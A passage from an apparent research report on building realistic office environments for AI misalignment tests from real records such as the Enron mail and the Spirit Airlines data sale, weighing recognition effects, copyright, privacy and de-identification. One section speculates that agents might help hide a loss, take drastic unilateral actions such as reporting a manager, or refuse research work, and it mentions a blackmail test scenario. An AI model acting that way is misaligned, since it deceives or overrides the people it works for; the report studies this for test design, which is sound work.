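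Business details, such as the power plant at Dabhol, can also still identify Enron. A designer can therefore replace details in stages, starting with the people and the company, then places, projects and partner firms, then dates and amounts, and finally the wording. Asking the model to name the source after each stage shows when recognition falls to the level of the invented control. Rewriting the text with a language model will usually hide the source best, but it also brings back the uniform style that designers used real email to avoid.

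Partial renaming can make the setting more artificial even as it makes the source harder to recognise. An old name left in a quoted reply is an error that real mail would rarely have. A large energy trader doing business with Dynegy in 2001 is also suspicious if its name is unfamiliar to the model.

### Could Enron's reputation change what an agent does?

It is conjecture that recognising Enron affects an agent's behaviour. The memorisation studies measured what models could recite and didn't test them on tasks in an Enron mailbox.

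An agent that recognises Enron might become more cautious. At an unknown company, a manager's request to leave a loss out of the weekly summary could have an innocent explanation, such as a pending correction. But the agent knows that Enron executives hid losses and that some went to prison, so it might refuse the same request or report the manager. The test would then understate how often the agent complies in ordinary companies.

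Results from other settings make this plausible. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that documented wrongdoing was one trigger for GPT-5.5's drastic actions in ordinary Petri tests. An agent that knows Enron's history already knows of documented wrongdoing, even if the mailbox contains no record of it. Souly and colleagues found that refusals by Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 depended mainly on the purpose of the research, and hardly at all on whether it threatened to replace the model. This suggests that an agent's beliefs about the purpose of a request can strongly affect how it responds.

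The effect could also be the opposite. An agent might treat a company that failed in 2001 as a story in which nobody can be hurt, and help hide the loss because that is what happened at Enron.

Comparing the original text with a renamed copy would show the combined effect of Enron's fame and reputation. To separate them, a researcher could run the same scenario in four versions: with Enron's name, with the name of an equally well-known energy company without a scandal, with an invented name, and with an invented name plus a news item about a fraud investigation. If misbehaviour differs between the first two versions, reputation is the likely cause, provided that the rest of the mail doesn't identify Enron. If the agent behaves similarly in the first and fourth versions, it is probably reacting to suspicion of fraud in general, and a designer could expect the same reaction at any company whose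 mail mentions a scandal.

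## Who may use these records, and on what terms?

The names in these records matter to the people named as well as to the validity of a test. Few of the Enron traders, people who wrote to tobacco companies, or open-source volunteers in the records could have expected a researcher to give their words to an AI agent. A designer using these records has to consider access, copyright, privacy and contract terms separately.

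Access means being able to get a copy of the records. Copyright determines who may copy the text, adapt it and publish the result. Privacy concerns the people the records describe, whoever owns the text. Contract covers what a researcher promised in exchange for the copy. Permission under one heading doesn't carry over to the others. For example, anyone can download an email about an Enron employee's divorce, but the download gives them no copyright in it, and the employee may still object to its use in a benchmark.

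The planned use matters too. A researcher who measures reply times in the mail on a local computer and publishes a table reveals nothing about any individual. Sending the same mail to a commercial model shares it with another company, and publishing the environment makes it public. Test transcripts can also republish the mail, because agents quote what they read. Using only the mail's themes raises fewer copyright problems than reusing its messages, because copyright protects wording but not facts or ideas.

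| Record | Who can get a copy | Who probably holds the copyright | What the user has promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Anyone | Enron's successors, individual writers, publishers of forwarded articles | Usually nothing |
| Avocado | Those who sign the licence | The company's successors and individual writers | To keep to the licence |
| Tobacco, opioid and Juul archives | Anyone | The companies and outside writers | To follow the library's terms of use |
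| Leaks such as Sony's | Anyone who finds them | The victims of the leak | Nothing, because no owner gave permission |
| Open-source code | Anyone | The contributors or their employers | To meet the conditions of the code's licence |
| Issues and mailing lists | Anyone | Usually the people who wrote them | To follow the hosting site's terms |

American law governs most of these collections. Other countries' rules differ, especially on privacy.

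### Enron's mail is a public record

Singh and colleagues warn EmailBench users that the public availability of the Enron mail does not establish a right to unrestricted reuse. The claim that the text is in the public domain still appears in research papers, including one from 2026, but Singh and colleagues' position is the better reading of American law.

A work is in the public domain when nobody holds copyright in it. This includes anything US federal employees write as part of their jobs, which may explain the confusion, since a federal agency released the emails. But FERC's staff did not write them, and publishing a document during an inquiry doesn't end the copyright in it. Enron, as the employer, would normally have owned what a trader wrote for work. A joke to a friend probably belonged to the person who wrote it, and a forwarded news story to its publisher. Copyright in work written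 for an employer lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. A work email from 2001 would therefore stay in copyright until at least 2098, assuming that FERC's posting in 2003 counts as publication.

The practical risk looks small. Carnegie Mellon has distributed the corpus for more than twenty years, Enron no longer trades, and old internal memos have almost no market. American researchers could also rely on fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying depending on its purpose, the type of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Academic testing is a favourable purpose, but a company selling a product full of Enron mail would have a weaker case. The emails are therefore more accurately described as "public record" than "public domain". A designer who publishes an environment under an open licence can license only their own additions, not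 the Enron text.

Privacy is the greater problem. FERC had left it to the companies, not their employees, to identify personal information. Enron missed the deadline, so most removals were made piecemeal after the release. FERC and Carnegie Mellon later withdrew some messages, and in 2013 the software firm Nuix and EDRM republished their version after removing more than 10,000 items containing personal, health or financial details.

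These removals didn't affect copies that other people already had. Cohen can't make anyone replace the versions he has withdrawn, and the corpus is also available on file-sharing networks. His notice asks users to respect the privacy of the people in the emails, many of whom had nothing to do with the conduct under investigation.

Formal ethics review may not catch the problem, because American rules on research with human subjects generally exempt studies that use only publicly available records. European data protection law is stricter. Information about a living person remains personal data after it becomes public, so a European laboratory would need a legal basis for using it. Designers anywhere can start from the 2015 release, run their own scan for identity and card numbers, provide an address for removal requests, and keep raw messages out of published transcripts.

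### Avocado and the court archives

Avocado's users sign a licence agreement that allows technology development, which could plausibly include a misalignment test. A designer should still ask the Linguistic Data Consortium about three uses of the mail before building anything. Sending messages to a commercial model may count as sharing them with a company that hasn't signed the agreement. Publishing the environment would show the mail, or text closely based on it, to other people who haven't signed. Quoting a message in a paper might also need permission.

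Publishing statistics raises fewer of these difficulties, so Avocado is better for measuring the second noise floor, the distance between two real companies, than for building a public test environment. Other researchers can check the results if they sign the same agreements.

The companies whose memos are in the tobacco and opioid archives didn't give up their copyright by being forced to disclose them, and the library that hosts the memos has no copyright to license. Research will usually have a good claim to be fair use, for much the same reasons as with Enron. The archives also contain the words of people who were never party to a lawsuit, such as smokers who wrote to a manufacturer. Their letters can show a designer how customers complain, but the designer doesn't need to keep their names.

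### Leaked records

No rights holder has licensed the Sony emails or the Conti chats. WikiLeaks made the Sony archive searchable, but it couldn't grant rights that belonged to the studio and its correspondents. How someone obtained a copy may also affect a fair use claim. In June 2025, a federal judge in a case against Anthropic treated training on lawfully bought books as fair use but did not extend that to a library built from pirated copies. The ruling concerned books and came from a single trial court, so it is only a warning for users of leaked mail.

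The main ethical argument for using leaks is that the exposure has already happened and one more reader adds little harm. Leaks also contain records that companies never release, such as years of internal chat. Another argument, specific to Conti, is that its members ran a criminal business and so have a weaker claim to confidentiality than office workers.

However, Sony's staff did nothing to invite the theft, and Conti's logs contain details about its victims as well as its members. A leak that few people still read becomes easier to find when someone packages it as a popular dataset. The people affected usually can't ask the thief to correct or delete the records. Regular use in research also makes stolen records more valuable, which may encourage further theft.

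Under these arguments, using a secure computer to measure the timing and length of Conti's messages is defensible, because lawful chat records are so scarce and the results identify nobody. Giving Sony's emails to an agent, or republishing them, is much harder to justify, because Enron and Avocado can supply office email that was not stolen.

### Open-source projects license their code, not always their conversations

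Under an open-source licence, anyone may copy and change the code, subject to conditions. The MIT licence mainly requires that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. The Apache 2.0 licence also requires people who distribute changed files to mark the changes. Some licences, such as the GPL, require those who distribute a modified version to offer its source code on the same terms. These conditions allow a designer to put the code inside an invented company.

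The terms for reusing issues, review comments and mailing list posts are less clear. A licence file normally covers the files in the repository, whereas an issue thread sits on the hosting site. Under GitHub's terms, anything a user adds to a licensed repository comes under that repository's licence, but it is debatable whether a bug report counts as an addition. The terms also let other users view public content and copy it within GitHub, which is narrower than permission to publish it in a separate dataset. On a mailing list, contributors usually keep the copyright in what they write, unless the organisation behind the list has its own rules.

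Attribution can conflict with realism. The designer may want to replace the contributors' names in the project's history with those of the invented staff, but the licence may require copies to keep the notices that credit the contributors. The designer can leave the notices in the source files, where real companies also have them, and rename only the commit authors. Renaming them also avoids linking volunteers to any sabotage that the scenario attributes to the invented staff. The environment's documentation can credit the original project.

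Stripe's blog posts have no open licence. WinSyn takes facts from one post and writes new text around them, which copyright generally allows. Copying whole paragraphs into a simulated employee's email would need a better justification.

### Invented wrongdoing attached to real people

Using these records in misalignment tests adds a harm that other uses don't. The scenarios need someone to behave badly, for example by hiding a loss, having an affair or forging a certificate. If a mailbox keeps its real names, the designer attributes this invented behaviour to a real person who may still be alive. Kyle Johnson, the executive in Anthropic's blackmail scenario, is fictional. If a designer moved the plot into an Enron mailbox and replaced Johnson with a real executive, the invented affair would appear among that executive's real emails.

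Enron's reputation makes such inventions more believable, even about staff who did nothing wrong. Companies can be harmed too. The steel-plant test linked a real steelmaker and its real customers to an invented scheme to falsify quality certificates.

Labelling the scenario as fiction helps while the label stays attached. But researchers publish transcripts so that others can check their work, and an excerpt can circulate without its label. Developers also train models on web text, and models have memorised the work addresses of Enron staff. A later model could likewise learn a false accusation from a transcript and repeat it to someone who asks about the person accused. In American law, a false and damaging statement of fact about an identifiable person can be defamatory. A disclaimer weakens a defamation claim but may not defeat it if readers could reasonably believe the statement.

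Designers can avoid most of this harm by replacing identities before they write the event. They make a table of every form in which each person appears, including telephone numbers and job titles, then give that person one invented identity throughout. They should also check that the invented name doesn't belong to someone else in the same industry. After checking the result, they should delete the table or store it separately, because anyone who has it could reverse the process.

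Changing names may not be enough to protect the people in the records. Each yes-or-no fact that is true of half a group halves the number of candidates, so eight such facts can be enough to identify one person among 150 (2⁸ = 256). A former colleague might need only three details, such as that the guilty manager ran gas trading in Houston, had recently moved from London and coached a children's football team. The model failed to name Enron in the contamination check, but that doesn't rule out a colleague recognizing the manager.

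The wrongdoer should therefore be fully invented, with none of their messages taken from real mail. But a character with no message history looks odd among colleagues who have hundreds of messages. The designer could make the character a recent hire, for whom a short history is normal. Blending several real employees would give the character a longer history, but the employees' writing styles might clash.

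### Buying the records of a closed company

Buying records is a newer route than using licences, court archives or leaks. Startups that shut down can now sell their old chats and emails through SimpleClosure, a company that helps founders wind up a business. The seller generally owns the copyright in what its staff wrote for work. The buyer gets recent records, often including the workplace chat that public collections lack. Former employees are normally not involved in the sale. Because a private sale doesn't need a judge's approval, outsiders may never learn who bought the records or how they were cleaned.

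Spirit Airlines' records were sold in bankruptcy court, where the terms became public and people could object. Spirit, an American low-cost airline, stopped flying in May 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), which drew on the court filings, Google won the auction for the airline's internal data on August 14 with a $10 million bid. Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to AI developers, was the backup bidder at $7.5 million.

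#### What was in the lot

The schedule of assets listed 100 million emails in 80,000 accounts dating from 2018, along with 500 million Microsoft Teams records and about 38 million files from the company's shared storage. It also listed 667,563 IT support tickets and 516 code repositories, with 43,170 proposed code changes and the discussion of each. Other items included board presentations, contract drafts with their edits, and 851,590 invoices. The staff records went back to August 1986 and covered 175,658 employees, with payroll entries and tax forms.

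The sale excluded customer data, including the profiles of 97.5 million passengers, as well as 15.8 million customer chat sessions and 30.9 million call recordings.

The size of the lot is uncertain. Infobae's *Google comprará datos de una aerolínea en liquidación para entrenar IA* (2026) relays a summary by the travel publication Skift of a later 157-page filing, which lists about 1.9 billion emails in 91,000 accounts and 664 million Teams items. The August schedule averages 1,250 emails per account, and the later filing about 21,000. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026), published after the judge approved the sale, still gives the smaller email count. Copies of the same message in many mailboxes, which are also common in the Enron corpus, could explain much of the gap, but the two counts may also cover different things.

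#### The objections

The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, a union with about 55,000 members, objected within days, though it wasn't trying to stop the sale. *‘Adding insult to injury’* (Hong, 2026) reports the union's argument that the employees' data was much more confidential than the customers' but much less protected. The terms excluded anything that data protection law treats as personal information, which could have covered staff. But they referred to consumers throughout, and the union wanted explicit protection for employees. Google replied that it would receive no personal information, because a third party would clean the data first.

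American bankruptcy law helps explain the imbalance. When a bankrupt company wants to sell customers' personal information against its own privacy policy, the court can appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser on the sale. The law has no equivalent for workers. CNA reports that in October the ombudsman in the Spirit case recommended approving the sale, provided it excluded passengers' personal information.

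The court postponed its decision several times while the objections grew. SiliconANGLE reports that Micro1, another supplier of training data, also tried to outbid Google after the auction. Pilots' and mechanics' unions joined the flight attendants in September. In an October 8 letter to the heads of Google and Spirit, 121 members of Congress argued that deleting names and email addresses does not necessarily make a dataset anonymous (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*). The head of the pilots' union warned that staff would stop filing safety reports if they could no longer trust the reports to stay secret (IBTimes UK, *Over 120 US Lawmakers Urge Google to Strip Spirit Staff's Medical*).

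In *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) point out that Google promised only Spirit that it would not identify anyone. Under the terms they examined, neither the workers nor their union could have enforced that promise. A buyer's promise protects people much less if the only other party to it will soon cease to exist. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji are lawyers at EPIC, a privacy organisation that filed a brief in support of the union.

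#### The revised terms

The unions withdrew their objections in November after Google accepted new conditions, and Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on November 17. Smalley reports that Lane found the procedures for de-identifying the data comply with applicable data protection laws. The table compares the terms.

| Term | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Staff records | Included, with payroll and tax forms | Medical, drug-test, disciplinary and identity records excluded; also payroll and biometric data, according to Skift |
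| Who removes identifying details | An agent that Google designates or accepts | Tonic AI |
| Standard | California's privacy law, and the federal health-privacy rule for health data | ISO 27559, an international standard |
| Who checks the result | The agent certifies it to Google's reasonable satisfaction | An independent assessor, chosen in consultation with the unions |
| Limits on Google | No intentional linking of data to a person | No attempt at re-identification; secure processing; confidentiality |

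The independent assessor is probably the most important change. Under the August terms, Google chose or approved the cleaner, paid it and judged its work. Shepardson's *Google agrees to addition privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* confirms that the unions now have a say in who reviews the result. The union calls the new standard stricter than the one Spirit had planned to use, though the outcome will depend on how Tonic AI applies it. A few months earlier, Tonic had promoted invented email as a replacement for Enron's.

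One clause could discourage thorough cleaning. Infobae, citing WIRED, reports that Google may withdraw if cleaning reduces the volume of data by more than 8%. Spirit's creditors would then receive nothing from Google, so the seller has a reason to keep deletions below that limit. Replacing a name with a code doesn't necessarily shrink the data, but deleting a whole conversation about someone's illness does. The clause therefore encourages substitution over deletion, even where deletion would protect people better.

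### Why de-identified office records can still point to people

The August terms required the cleaning to preserve "referential integrity across the data set", meaning the links between records. If an employee becomes Person 4817 in one email, the same code replaces that employee in chat messages, calendars and shift records. A designer needs these links to follow a conversation or measure who writes to whom.

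The links also make it easier to identify people. If a single message mentions that Person 4817 spoke at a named conference, the conference programme might reveal their name, and every other record with that code would then be tied to a known person. Spread over the forty years from 1986 to 2026, 175,658 employees come to about 12 new starters a day, so an exact start date alone would leave about a dozen candidates on average. Some dates would leave more, because airlines train new crew in groups. Shifting all of one person's dates by the same random number of days would hide the start date, but that person's calendar would no longer match everyone else's.

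Free text is harder to clean than a payroll table, where the names are in a known column. People mention colleagues by nickname, refer to "the captain who fainted in Denver", or misspell a surname. If 60 million of the messages contained an identifying detail and a program caught 99.9% of them (both figures are invented), it would still miss 60,000. The assessor will probably have to check a sample, which is least likely to contain the failures that matter most, such as a message about a rare illness.

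Opinions differ on how well de-identification works, and Google has argued both sides. The privacy lawyer Alan Chapell, quoted in PPC Land, points out that Google has resisted sharing search data with rivals in competition cases by arguing that such data is almost impossible to anonymise. Search queries and office email are different kinds of data, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other. But email contains far more context about each person than a list of searches, so it is hard to see why email should be easier to anonymise.

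The legal test for anonymity also varies by jurisdiction. PPC Land reports that European data protection authorities adopted a framework in July 2026 under which data may not count as anonymous if someone could draw a specific conclusion about an individual from it, even without isolating that person's record. Records that are anonymous enough for a New York court might therefore still be personal data in Europe, and a European researcher who received a copy would need to check this separately.

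### What a purchase solves

As a realism reference, Spirit's archive would correct several faults of the public collections. Its email begins in 2018, so it reflects the use of phones, shared documents and workplace chat. It also includes kinds of records missing from the public collections. With these, a researcher could do what no public collection allows: follow one problem from a support ticket to a chat, a meeting, a code change and an invoice, and measure how long each step took.

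The archive would still represent a single, unusual company. Many airline staff work away from a desk, and Spirit went through two bankruptcies in its last two years. Customer support is still missing because the sale excluded passengers' chats and calls. The November exclusions also removed much of the material that a misalignment test needs to portray realistically, such as disciplinary files and medical records. Workers had good reason to insist on these exclusions, but a designer who used the cleaned archive to estimate how often an office agent encounters sensitive material would get too low a figure, as with Enron after its removals.

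Buying the records only partly settles who owns them. Spirit promised that it owned the assets and had the authority to sell them, but otherwise sold them as is, with no guarantee that they were free of infringement. A supplier who emailed Spirit may still own the copyright in that email, so the buyer must rely on fair use for part of the mailbox, much as an Enron researcher does.

### Consent, and who can check the results

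Spirit's workers never agreed to the sale. Their unions negotiated and won real concessions, which Ari Ezra Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, called a fairly good result for employees. He also suggested a simpler rule banning the sale of such data. Unlike most American private-sector workers, Spirit's staff had unions with lawyers. The staff of a closed startup would probably have neither a union nor a court hearing at which to object. A buyer could ask them directly, give them time to opt out and share some of the price with them. That would take time and leave gaps in conversations wherever one participant refused, but it would come closer to consent than the Spirit sale did.

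Google has said it wants to use the records to train AI models and develop products, and it has not announced plans to build test environments from them. If it did, outsiders would have trouble checking the results. Anyone can recompute a statistic from the Enron mail, and anyone who signs the licence can do the same with Avocado, but only Google will hold the cleaned Spirit archive. The August terms allowed Google to share the data with recipients who accepted the same limits on re-identification, but the duty of confidentiality added in November may make sharing harder.

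Training on the archive would also make it less useful for testing, because a Gemini model trained on Spirit's chats might recognise an environment built from them. If Google wanted to test its own models on the archive, it would need to set part of it aside before the first training run. Ideally it would reserve whole departments, because training on one half of a conversation would help a model recognise the other half. Google could also publish distributions of message length, reply time and thread depth for large groups of staff. Other researchers could then compare their generated companies with a modern employer without reading anyone's messages, though they would have to trust Google's figures.
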